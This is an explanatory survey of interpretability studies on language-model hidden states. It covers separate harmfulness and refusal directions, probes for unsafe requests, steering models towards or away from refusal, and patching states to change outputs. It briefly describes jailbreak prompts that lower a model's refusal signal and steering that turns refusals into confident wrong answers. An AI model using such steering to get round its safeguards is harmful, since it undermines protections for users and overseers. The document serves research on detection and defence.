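Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a probe that tells the two groups apart may have detected either the harmfulness of the request or the coming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by adding plainly worded requests that the model handled wrongly, including harmless ones it refused and harmful ones it accepted.

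The researchers took hidden states from the last token of the request and from the last token of the template. At each position, they formed one cluster from refused harmful requests and one from accepted harmless requests. They then checked which cluster the mistaken cases were closer to. One of their measures compares cosine similarities:

score = similarity to the refused harmful cluster − similarity to the accepted harmless cluster

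With invented numbers, a harmful request that the model accepts might have similarities of 0.82 and 0.74 at the request's last token, giving a score of 0.08. At the template's last token, the similarities might be 0.60 and 0.71, giving −0.11. The sign of the score would then match the harmfulness of the request at the first position and the model's decision at the second. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern for both kinds of mistake:

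| Request | Closer cluster at the request's last token | Closer cluster at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

They also examined the neighbouring positions, averaging over the middle layers. The request's last token was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched their harmfulness, in every model tested.

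The result at the template's last token is less surprising than the one at the request's last token. The final state at the template's last token determines the first word of the reply, so by the last layer it must distinguish a refusal that starts with "Sorry" from an ordinary answer. The architecture doesn't require the request's last token to represent harmfulness, or to do so correctly when the model then makes the wrong decision.

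On jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards, the refusal score was low overall, but the harmfulness score remained high for some. Zhao and colleagues used the states at the request's last token to build a classifier for unsafe requests. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of one group of jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

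All of this evidence comes from decoding, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for it. The state at the template's last token might also represent harmfulness, but less accurately. If the model misjudged a harmful request as harmless there, the request would land in the accepted cluster and the model would accept it, so the clusters would look the same under either explanation.

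### Steering along two directions

To rule out this explanation, Zhao and colleagues changed the hidden states. They calculated a harmfulness direction from the request's last token and a refusal direction from the template's last token:

harmfulness direction = mean state for harmful requests − mean state for harmless requests

refusal direction = mean state for refused requests − mean state for accepted requests

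In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. This alone doesn't prove that they represent different properties, because a model could encode one property in different directions at different positions.

Adding either direction to the states of harmless requests made the models refuse them, so refusals could not tell the directions apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. In this test, the word that signals harm is an agreeable one, while the word that resembles a refusal signals that the request is safe:

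| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

The refusal direction seems to favour words of refusal, whatever they mean in context. Adding it to the harmful request changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", the answer for a safe request. A direction that made requests seem more harmful would have left "Certainly" in place. The cake request is less informative, because "No" could mean either that the model's assessment had not changed or that the direction favours the word "No".

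In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction is named for its function, and that it may work shallowly, by triggering refusal tokens. They would expect mixed results without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", with the model sometimes declining to answer.

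Because the steering tests are interventions, they support the claim that the two directions have different effects, but they don't show how the assessment of harmfulness normally influences the decision to refuse. The template's last token might copy the assessment from the request's last token, or compute its own from the rest of the request. Blocking attention between the two positions would test for copying, but Zhao and colleagues leave this kind of circuit analysis to future work.

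They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more with the type of harm than the refusal direction does. This may be because a refusal can begin with the same few words whether the request concerns weapons or fraud. *HARC* (2026) builds on the separation between the two directions with a training method that links them in both the prompt and the reply.

### Safety signals at the assistant header

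The assistant header normally appears only before a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) also inserted it partway through replies to test what information its tokens carry about the reply so far. They used 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations for training and 3,000 for validation. Every 25 tokens, up to 500, they saved the hidden states of the last generated token and of a header token inserted at that point. They then trained linear probes on these states to distinguish harmful from harmless conversations.

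Probes on the header tokens reached more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and gpt-oss, and were consistently more accurate than probes on the last generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the word "assistant" often gave the clearest signal. Any special token from the header was far more informative than an ordinary line break, so an extra position alone doesn't explain the result.

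Most of these measurements come from the middle of a reply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that this Llama model's states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped directly after the prompt, and that the header's states separated more clearly as the reply grew. They saw the overlap in a two-dimensional map, which can hide differences in the full space. The 99.5% accuracy shows how well header tokens can summarise a conversation, but not how much the original header holds before the reply's first word.

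The overlap may also fit the findings of Zhao and colleagues. If the state at the end of the template mainly reflects the decision, harmful requests that a model accepts should look much like harmless ones there. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different prompts and labels.

The probe results come only from decoding. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also inserted a header into a harmful reply and let models continue writing after it, and the models often refused. Because this intervention changes the text rather than a hidden state, it shows that the header can prompt a refusal, but not which of the header's hidden states or layers matter.

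### Predicting success before the first token

The template's last token may also contain signs of how well the model will do. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming tasks, and the model's first attempt passed the tests for about 40% of them. Di Cicco trained a linear probe to predict whether the attempt would pass from the hidden state of the last prompt token.

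A probe that always predicted failure would be right about 60% of the time, so accuracy would be a poor measure. Di Cicco used the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen solved task than to a randomly chosen failed one (counting ties as half):

AUC = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one solved and one failed task

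Suppose two solved tasks receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed ones receive 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four ways to pair a solved task with a failed one, three give the solved task the higher score, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Over 50 random divisions into training and test tasks, the probe achieved an average AUC of 0.881. However, prompt length alone gave 0.657, and a hidden state can easily reflect length. To control for this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each of the state's 2,560 entries:

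*hᵢ* = *aᵢ* + *bᵢ* *n* + *rᵢ*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are fitted values, and *rᵢ* is the part of entry *i* that the line doesn't explain. A probe trained only on these remainders still reached 0.842. Three models that used only prompt length, but were more flexible than a line, reached at most 0.657, so a curved relationship between length and success doesn't explain the probe's performance either.

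Besides length, task difficulty could help a probe. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a probe that detected difficult problems from their wording would score well even if the state contained nothing specific to this model's chances of solving them. Di Cicco also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so the probe might partly detect which tasks call for long programs.

Di Cicco tested only the last prompt token, so the study also does not show that the information is concentrated there. The probes used layers 29 to 36 of 36, and the results were nearly the same across these layers. The evidence comes from decoding the hidden states of one model, and whether the model uses the signal when writing its code remains untested.

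### Refusing or making up an answer

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* controls more strictly for what a probe can learn from the question itself. Kazei (2026) gave 784 factual questions to models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Many of the questions were about events after the models' training data ended. When a model doesn't know the answer, it can say so or confabulate, which means confidently giving a wrong answer.

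Kazei trained probes on the last prompt token's state and compared them with four classifiers that used no hidden states, only the question's words, length, subject area, expected difficulty and any year it mentioned. Only a probe's margin over the best of the four counts as evidence that the hidden state adds information beyond these features.

This margin was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B for telling refusals from confabulations. In Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test runs. All of Qwen's refusals were on questions about recent events. When Kazei compared them only with wrong answers to questions of that kind, the margin rose to 9.6 points, so the probe was detecting more than whether a question was about recent events.

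Predicting whether an answer would be correct was harder. On the same questions, the margin in Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 points, again within the variation between runs. On the PopQA and TriviaQA question sets, the margins were 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did about as poorly on PopQA as the smaller one, so size doesn't explain the gap. Kazei suspects the gap comes from a stage in Llama's training that teaches it to refuse questions it tends to get wrong, but the models differ in other ways too.

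These results make the AUC of 0.881 for programming tasks harder to interpret. Di Cicco compared the probe with prompt length, which it beat by 0.224, but not with a classifier given the full wording of the task. The probe's margin over such a classifier could be much smaller, or it could still be large, as it was for Llama on factual questions.

### Pushing the last prompt token towards refusal

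Kazei also tested the refusal signal by intervention. In Qwen3-1.7B, the experiment added the probe's direction to the last prompt token's state after the last of the 28 layers, so that only a final rescaling and the unembedding remained. It did this only once, before the first output token, with a push about 0.9 times as long as the average state. The push away from refusal was about 1.2 times as long. Each group contained 30 questions:

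| Original answer | Push | Opens like a refusal | Complete reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | None | 10% | No refusals |
| Wrong | Towards refusal | 97% | 30% refusals |
| Refusal | None | 100% | 100% refusals |
| Refusal | Away from refusal | 0% | 17% refusals, 77% wrong answers |
| Correct | None | 0% | 100% correct |
| Correct | Towards refusal | 63% | 57% correct |
| Correct | Away from refusal | 0% | 93% correct |

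The push almost always changed the opening of a wrong answer, but only about a third of these replies became real refusals. The others began with phrases like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. When Kazei forced the same opening words without changing the hidden state, about a third of the replies again became refusals. This fits with the push being applied after the last layer, where changing the state affects only the choice of the first output token.

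The probe's direction is also closely tied to that first token. When Kazei applied the unembedding to this direction, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", the word that began nearly all of Qwen's refusals. Much of what the probe detects just before the output may simply be the next word.

Zhao and colleagues found the same shallow effect for their refusal direction, but Kazei studied missing knowledge rather than harmful requests and did not test whether the two directions are the same. Kazei also found the refusal direction by two other methods. The three versions were 50 to 81 degrees apart but had nearly the same effect on the replies. A large angle between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things, and so is the cosine similarity of 0.1 in Llama 2.

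Kazei points out that an intervention this late doesn't locate the earlier computation that leads to a refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, a push of similar relative size at layer 19 turned 40% of wrong answers into refusals. Pushes in random directions did so in 3 to 20% of cases across the two sizes Kazei compared. Llama 3.2 3B gave only 12 wrong answers to test, too few for a clear result.

Pushing along the direction that predicts correctness had no comparable effect. It changed few answers, and pushing either way had similar results. The signal that separates correct from incorrect answers can thus be partly decoded, but there is no evidence that Qwen3-1.7B uses it.

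### What probes at the last token miss

A probe at the end of a text can detect only information that the model has moved to that position. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, compared such probes with classifiers that can use the states at every position. In their first test, they inserted personal data into half of about 1,100 long documents and trained classifiers on Qwen3.5-9B's hidden states to find the affected ones. On 100 test documents, a classifier that received a single vector was right 72% of the time, while both classifiers with access to all positions were right every time.

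The paper calls the weaker classifier a last-token probe but describes its input as an average over final-layer states. Averaging dilutes a short passage in a document of about 2,000 tokens, so the result may say more about averages than about the last token. In four further tasks, the probe did use the last token's final-layer state. These are the accuracies for the same model:

| Task | Last token only | MultiMax, all positions | Speculative probe, all positions |
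|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user's request contradict the system prompt? | 80.2% | 92.9% | 90.1% |
| Does the model's reasoning go round in circles? | 89.5% | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| Does the reasoning explore several hypotheses? | 76.5% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
| Is the prompt unsafe? | 74.1% | 80.5% | 76.2% |

MultiMax scores every position and keeps the highest value, so a single revealing token can be enough:

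score = Σ*ₕ* maxⱼ *vₕ* · *φ*(*xⱼ*)

where *xⱼ* is the state at position *j*, *φ* is a small trained network and each *vₕ* is a learned vector that responds to a different pattern. The speculative probe adds one trained vector to the end of the text and runs it through a small extra layer, which the model already has for guessing several tokens ahead. Through attention, this layer can collect information from all earlier positions.

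The largest gap in the table, 12.7 points, is for contradictions between the system prompt (the operator's instructions) and the user's request. There is almost no gap for repetitive reasoning. A model that is repeating itself can use that fact to predict the next word, which may be why the last token already reflects it. The two tasks about reasoning don't test the moment before a reply, because their last token comes from text a model has already written.

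The classifiers differ in layer as well as position. MultiMax used states from a middle layer, while the last-token probe used the final layer, where the state must support next-token prediction. Part of MultiMax's advantage may therefore come from depth. Depth is unlikely to explain all of it, because the speculative probe also uses final-layer states and still did better than the last-token probe on all four tasks with this model. However, the speculative probe has the further advantage of an extra layer that processes those states.

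The ranking also changed with the data. When Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov tested the unsafe-prompt classifiers on a different dataset without retraining them, MultiMax and the last-token probe both scored 69.0%, while a version of the speculative probe with two added vectors scored 79.0%. MultiMax's higher accuracy on the original data may have come partly from patterns specific to that data.

These comparisons involve only decoding, and a property that the last-token probe misses may still be available to the model at earlier positions.

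## Is the last prompt token's state enough for a whole answer?

Kazei's push at the last prompt token often changed only the opening of a reply. Later output tokens can attend to the prompt again through the KV cache, so the last prompt token's state may be enough for the first output token but far from enough for the hundredth.

A patch at the last prompt token can influence later tokens by changing the first output token, which becomes part of the text, and by changing the keys and values cached at the patched position. The patch changes that position's cache only in later layers. Replacing the state after layer 14 of a 26-layer model affects layers 15 to 26, while replacing it after layer 29 of 32 affects only the last three. Earlier positions keep their original keys and values, so if the prompt contains the instruction, the model can still attend to it when generating later tokens. Otherwise,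 task information can reach those tokens only through the patched position and the text generated so far.

### Reading a few tokens ahead

GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York". *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the state that leads to "New" already contains "York". The researchers took the state of a text's last token at one layer and inserted it into an unrelated prompt. Some prompts were fixed phrases, such as a request for more information. The main test used a prompt of ten vectors trained to bring out as much of the state's content as possible. For comparison, the researchers also trained a linear model to predict the later hidden states directly.

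The table shows how often each method gave the same token as GPT-J, at its best layer:

| Method | Next token | One further | Two further | Three further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear model | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |

Predicting the token after next from the state worked better than guessing it from only the word before it, which succeeded 20.1% of the time, so the state contains some information about that token. This information was easiest to read in the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read in the last layer.

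Pal and colleagues gave both prompt methods the tokens in between, which made later tokens easier to predict. When the model had to predict what follows "New York", for example, it already had "New York" in its text. The fixed prompt's accuracy rises with distance, probably because each step adds one more real token. The researchers give no baseline for the last two columns, so it is unclear how much of the 43.7% and 46.9% comes from the state. They also tested only places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token of the original text, which favours predictable passages.

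### Answers with several parts

Hendel and colleagues used tasks with one-token answers. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested task vectors on 3,096 more varied tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or sorting headlines by subject. They took each vector from Llama-3-8B after seven examples. Another language model then gave each reply produced with the vector two scores from 0 to 10, one for format and one for correctness.

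Vectors from layer 15 worked best, but even their average mark for correctness was below 3. Marks for format were consistently higher, so the vectors conveyed the kind of answer better than its content.

With a single vector, the model translated a whole sentence about a dystopian novel into French almost as well as it did with examples. But when the task was to label every word of "We love to travel in the summer" with its part of speech, it just repeated the sentence, so length alone doesn't explain the failure. One difference is that once the first French words of a translation are in the text, the model can rely partly on them to continue.

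To see what happens when an answer has distinct parts, Tikhonov and colleagues had the model turn descriptions of cars into short records with three fields, for colour, city and model. They compared the ordinary task vector, inserted once at the arrow, with a series of states from the last example's record, each inserted at the matching token of the new record. The table gives the average probability of the right token over 100 descriptions:

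| Token to predict | No patch | One vector at the arrow | State from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector from the arrow had almost no effect. The results for the field names are hard to interpret because the same word follows in both records, so the inserted state may have supplied that word. The results for the contents are more informative, because a state that preceded "Berlin" in the example led to "Sydney" in the new record. That state must have encoded that a city came next, but not which city. Li and colleagues found the same dependence on intermediate tokens at the commas in their lists.

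A single vector can also not be enough for a one-word answer, as Dong and colleagues found for tasks that run in both directions.

### Adding a persona to a task

Xu's prompts have the form "As X, do Y", where X is a persona, such as a litigator, and Y is a task, such as recommending a book. Each prompt has three variants, in which a neutral persona ("a thoughtful person"), a neutral task or both replace the specific ones. Writing 0 for the neutral version, the separate effects of persona and task on a hidden state *h* are

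Δ(X) = *h*(X, 0) − *h*(0, 0)

Δ(Y) = *h*(0, Y) − *h*(0, 0)

and whatever these two do not explain is the interaction:

interaction = *h*(X, Y) − *h*(0, 0) − Δ(X) − Δ(Y)

If the interaction were zero, the state for the full prompt would equal *h*(0, 0) + Δ(X) + Δ(Y). Xu replaced the real state with this sum and measured how far the model's predictions moved over the next ten tokens of the original answer. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

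KL = Σ *P*(token) log [*P*(token) / *Q*(token)], over all tokens in the vocabulary

Here *P* is the original model's probability and *Q* is the patched model's. The KL is 0 if the two agree. If the original model is certain of a token, a KL of 0.1 means the patched model gives that token a probability of 90%, and a KL of 3 means it gives it 5%.

These are the median values in Gemma-2-2B for 48 combinations of long persona descriptions and tasks:

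| Position of the replaced state | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.072 | 0.229 | 0.518 |
| First output token | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.157 |
| Second output token | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.138 |

For short personas such as "Yoda", the median at the last prompt token rose from 0.0004 at layer 6 to 1.371 at layer 18. Two small Qwen models showed the same rise towards later layers. So near the start of the answer, the effects of persona and task are roughly additive in the early and middle layers. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) likewise used addition to approximate the vector for a complex task in models that process both images and text.

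The KL values are low partly because the persona's description stayed in the prompt, where the layers after the patch and all later tokens could attend to it again. A replacement that left the persona out might also have had a low KL in the early layers, but Xu reports no such comparison.

A second experiment does include one. Xu had the model write 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations and counted the replies with at least one word typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer. In one condition, Xu subtracted Δ(X) from the last prompt token's state at layer 14:

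| Condition | Replies with a typical word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 66.7% |
| State replaced by the sum of the effects | 58.3% |
| Persona effect subtracted from the state | 62.5% |
| Task alone, no persona in the prompt | 4.2% |

Replacing the state with the sum seems to preserve the persona, but so does subtracting the persona's effect. The test therefore can't confirm that the sum is right, though it does show that later tokens don't depend on the persona information in this one state.

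Xu then tested the reverse, keeping the state but not the text. The prompt now began "As a thoughtful person", and Xu inserted states from the full prompt at the last token. Without an inserted state, the median KL from the original answer was 3.05. Inserting the true state at layer 14 lowered it only to 2.64. For a token the original model was certain of, this would raise the probability from 4.7% to 7.1%.

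The sum of the effects did worse than the true state, with a KL of 2.84. Inserting such sums at three layers at once gave a KL of 2.81, and at nine layers 3.01. Patching more layers at the same position therefore didn't help. Xu suggests that fixing the state at many layers interrupts the model's normal processing there.

The last prompt token's state at layer 14 is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for the persona. Both results fit the idea that the answer's tokens get the persona directly from its description. Blocking their attention to the description would test this more directly. Measuring the KL of each token separately would also help, since a single figure for all ten tokens could hide a good match on the first.

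### States from written-out reasoning

A state from the prompt can't contain the results of steps the model hasn't written yet. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) therefore took states from Llama-3.1-8B's written reasoning. The model solved 84.6% of 1,319 school arithmetic problems when it wrote out the steps, but only 8.7% when the prompt told it to give just the number. The researchers replaced the last prompt token's state in the direct-answer prompt with the state of one token from the reasoning about the same problem. The model could then write up to 400 tokens, and the last number counted as its answer.

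For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 99.7%. These numbers say little about a typical patch, because the researchers tried every token of the reasoning in about half of the layers. With about 170 tokens per problem in Llama, this makes some 2,700 patches. Even if each patch had only a 0.2% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

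1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.995

The real patches succeeded much more often than this, though they were not independent. Depending on the layer, 18 to 33% succeeded in Llama and 24 to 35% in Qwen.

The content of the inserted state usually mattered. Mehrafarin and colleagues took patches that had succeeded and replaced the inserted states with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% still led to the right answer. In those cases, disturbing the last prompt token's state may have been enough to weaken the instruction to give only a number.

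### A finished solution or a fresh start?

A successful patch might deliver the solution, or it might make the model start reasoning in writing, which the prompt had forbidden. Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted Llama's outputs by type, which makes it possible to distinguish the two:

| What the model wrote after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Complete reasoning in sentences | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
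| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

The remaining outputs were empty, contained no answer or made little sense. The most common output was an answer alone, which was correct barely more often than without a patch. Most successes must therefore come from patches that led the model to write out steps. In those cases, the model works out the solution in its text and can attend to the question again at every token.

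In Llama, 33.6% of patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded, compared with 22.0% from the last. This also suggests that patches don't mainly deliver solutions, because if they did, states from near the end of the reasoning should work best. When the model had enough room to write, the best single combination of token and layer in the first quarter led to the right answer for up to 80% of problems, close to the 84.6% that the model solves with ordinary reasoning. No combination from the other quarters exceeded 24%.

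When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter worked best, but only after a search over at least 50 combinations. Some late states therefore seem to contain the answer, though not in a predictable place.

Patching in states from verbs succeeded in 41.8% of cases, compared with 13.2% for states from the numbers in a calculation. Patches from verbs often produced complete reasoning, while those from numbers mostly produced another number. A verb such as "find" may simply be a good place to begin a sentence of reasoning.

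Patches sometimes succeeded even when the original reasoning had gone wrong. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The model originally calculated 145% of 200 as 29 and gave a total of 229 pieces of fruit. After a patch from the word "find", it calculated 45% of 200 as 90, then added 290 pears to 200 bananas to get 490. The inserted state need not have contained 490, because the model did the whole calculation again in writing. With thousands of attempts per problem, some will avoid the original mistake. A successful patch may therefore often give the model another chance to find the "solution" of the paper's title, rather than supply it.

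### Directions built from the right answers

In a follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tried to combine the successful states. For each question, they averaged the reasoning states whose patches had led to the right answer (*c*⁺) and those whose patches had failed (*c*⁻). From these they formed a direction *d*, and they turned the last prompt token's state *z* to point along it without changing its length:

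*d* = *c*⁺ − 0.5 *c*⁻

*z*′ = ‖*z*‖ *d* / ‖*d*‖

They did this once, before the first output token, at layer 29 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The averages cover 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations:

| Condition | Llama: correct | Llama: tokens written | Qwen: correct | Qwen: tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
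| Written reasoning | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Each question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Average direction of the task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |
| Average of the failed states alone | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |

The 85% doesn't measure what the model can do by itself, because sorting the states required the correct answers. For a true-or-false question, the successful states are those that made the model give the correct word, so the direction may do little more than favour that word. On one such task, evaluating logical expressions, Llama reached 100% while writing three tokens on average. Turning the state towards the failed states left 7% correct, far below the 50% expected from guessing. (A reply without a readable answer also counts as wrong.)

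When a task needs a calculation, the directions seem to start it. On the earlier study's arithmetic problems, Llama wrote 39 tokens on average and solved 86%. Asked how much money Ali has after adding half of Leila's $100 to his $21, it answered 121 without the intervention. With the intervention, it wrote that it would add $21 and $50, and answered $71.

The average direction of a task can't contain the answer to every question, but it could contain a general signal to write out steps. The results fit this idea. With the average direction, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 32% on the school problems and from 0% to 48% on long arithmetic expressions, but by no more than ten points on any of the other 23 tasks. With each question's own direction, accuracy reached 86% and 82% on the same two tasks, so these directions must also contain something specific to the question, perhaps the first step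 or the answer.

The model works best without further intervention after the first token. When Mehrafarin and Konstas turned the state fully towards *c*⁺ at every output token, accuracy fell to 6% in both models. The single intervention comes so late in the network that it changes the cache in only three layers. Most of what later tokens use must therefore come from the question and the text written so far.

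Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the right direction from the direct-answer prompt alone. Using the predicted directions worked no better than not intervening. Shifting the last prompt token's state in the right direction can therefore lead to the right answer, but there is no sign that the state contains the information needed to find that direction.

### Compressing an instruction into one vector

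The results for personas and for records with several fields suggest that one vector can't replace much of a prompt. But in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) replaced a whole instruction with one vector and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

They ran Llama-3.1-8B on an instruction such as "Give me the capital city of a country I name" and saved the states of all its tokens after layer 12. A small network assigned each state a weight *wᵢ*, and the compressed instruction was the weighted sum

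*v* = Σᵢ *wᵢ* *h*(12, *i*)

In a second run, Ardoin and colleagues replaced the instruction in the system message with a meaningless placeholder token, and the user's message contained only a word such as "Italy". They then overwrote the placeholder's state at layer 2 with *v*. They had trained the small network on eight tasks so that the model would give the right answers, without changing the model itself.

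| Prompt | Eight familiar tasks, new wording | Three new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder without the vector | 34.0% | 18.5% |
| Placeholder with the vector | 85.4% | 63.0% |
| Full instruction | 86.9% | 95.0% |

The loss was small only on the familiar tasks. On the new tasks (adding numbers, giving chemical symbols and translating from French), it was 32 points. On the wordings used in training, the vector did better than the full instruction (89.2% compared with 85.8%), probably because the training added something that the instruction doesn't state, such as the expected form of the answer.

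Xu's true state closed about 13% of the gap between the prompts with and without the persona. Ardoin and colleagues' vector closed 97% of the gap on familiar tasks and 58% on new ones. The measures differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the contrast is too large to come from that difference alone.

Lack of space in the vector is probably not the reason. In a separate test, Ardoin and colleagues trained one vector to hold up to nine tasks. The user selected a task by its number, and they saw no clear loss of accuracy.

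Xu used the state that the model had formed at the last prompt token, while the compressed vector draws on every token of the instruction. For 100 rewordings of a question about a company's industry, the network gave the largest weight to "industry", "field" or "sector" 85% of the time, and often gave the second largest to the question mark. The compressed vector's success therefore shows that one vector can hold a short instruction, but not that the model collects the instruction at the last prompt token.

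Where the vector is inserted may matter as much. The placeholder comes before the user's message, so "Italy", the chat template and every output token can attend to the vector in 30 of the model's 32 layers, much as they would attend to the instruction. Xu inserted the persona after the task, halfway up the network, so the model processed the task's words without the persona, and the output tokens could attend to it in only about half of the layers. Accuracy fell when Ardoin and colleagues moved the insertion from the placeholder towards the reply.

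They also trained their vector to work where they inserted it, whereas Xu used an ordinary state without adjusting it. Yang, Cho and colleagues similarly found that trained task vectors worked better than extracted ones.

Finally, naming a capital is a simpler task than following a persona. Once the model has determined that it should name a capital, "Rome" completes the task, and a reply counts as correct if it contains that word. A persona influences word choice throughout a reply, and different sentences may draw on different parts of its description. The KL also counts every change in the probabilities, even when two replies are equally good.

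No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. Training a compressed vector for Xu's personas and scoring 80-token replies would show whether the method also works for long answers. Inserting the same vector at the last prompt token would then show how much the result depends on the vector's position.

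## When does a successful patch mislead about where the work is done?

Ardoin and colleagues controlled a model's answers from a placeholder token, where the model would normally keep no instruction. A patch can therefore succeed at a place that plays no part in an ordinary run. The opposite error also occurs when replacing an important component has little effect because other components compensate for it.

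### Copying and computing

In the invented Rome example, restoring the last position's state after layer 3 brought back most of the preference for "Italy". The patch would have this effect whether layer 3 computed the country or copied it from the city's position, where earlier layers had computed it.

Patching a component's input and output separately can distinguish copying from computation. A component that only copies has the same information in both, while one that computes has the information it needs in its input and the result only in its output. In the weekday experiments, the MLP at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B showed the pattern expected of computation.

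### Several routes to one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. They used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

An operation called locking copies the name's state after some layer into all higher layers at the same position, so those layers can't add anything to it. If the model still answers "German", the name needs no further processing after that layer. On average, the state could first be locked without changing the answer after layer 4.6 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and after layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36.

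The other operation, isolating, tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough to process the name. The first chosen layer receives the name's starting vector, and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. The skipped layers receive states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer is still "German", the model did not need the skipped layers to process the name.

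Hochman and colleagues built up each set step by step, always skipping as many layers as possible. In their illustration, a jump from the starting vector to layer 5 gives "English", but a jump to layer 4 preserves "German", so layer 4 joins the path. From there, the search can jump to layer 8. They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end as early as it had in the locking test:

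| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average last layer of the primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path lengths count the starting vector as one step. Most facts thus need several layers, and for about four in five facts, a second set of layers also works. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other. Restoring a fact by patching one layer therefore doesn't show that only that layer could have supplied it.

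Even the state at the end of a path is often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues inserted it into all higher layers but gave the earlier layers states from the other person's prompt, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of primary paths and Qwen on 56.1%. Later tokens can attend to the name at every layer, so some may already have used an earlier state.

To test this, the researchers patched the inputs and outputs of path layers separately. They gave a layer the other person's state as input but restored its correct output. Tokens that attend to the name in that layer receive information about the wrong person, while the next layer on the path still gets the right state. If the answer doesn't change, the layer matters only for what it contributes at the name's position. In LLaMA, 50.1% of primary paths and 80.6% of alternative paths needed at least one layer that also supplied later tokens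 directly. In both models, about 15% of all paths needed the first layer to do this, which surprised the researchers because the fact should not be available so early.

The step-by-step search can miss paths, so there may be more redundancy than it found. But the alternative paths appeared only under intervention, and Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses them in ordinary runs or they are remnants of training.

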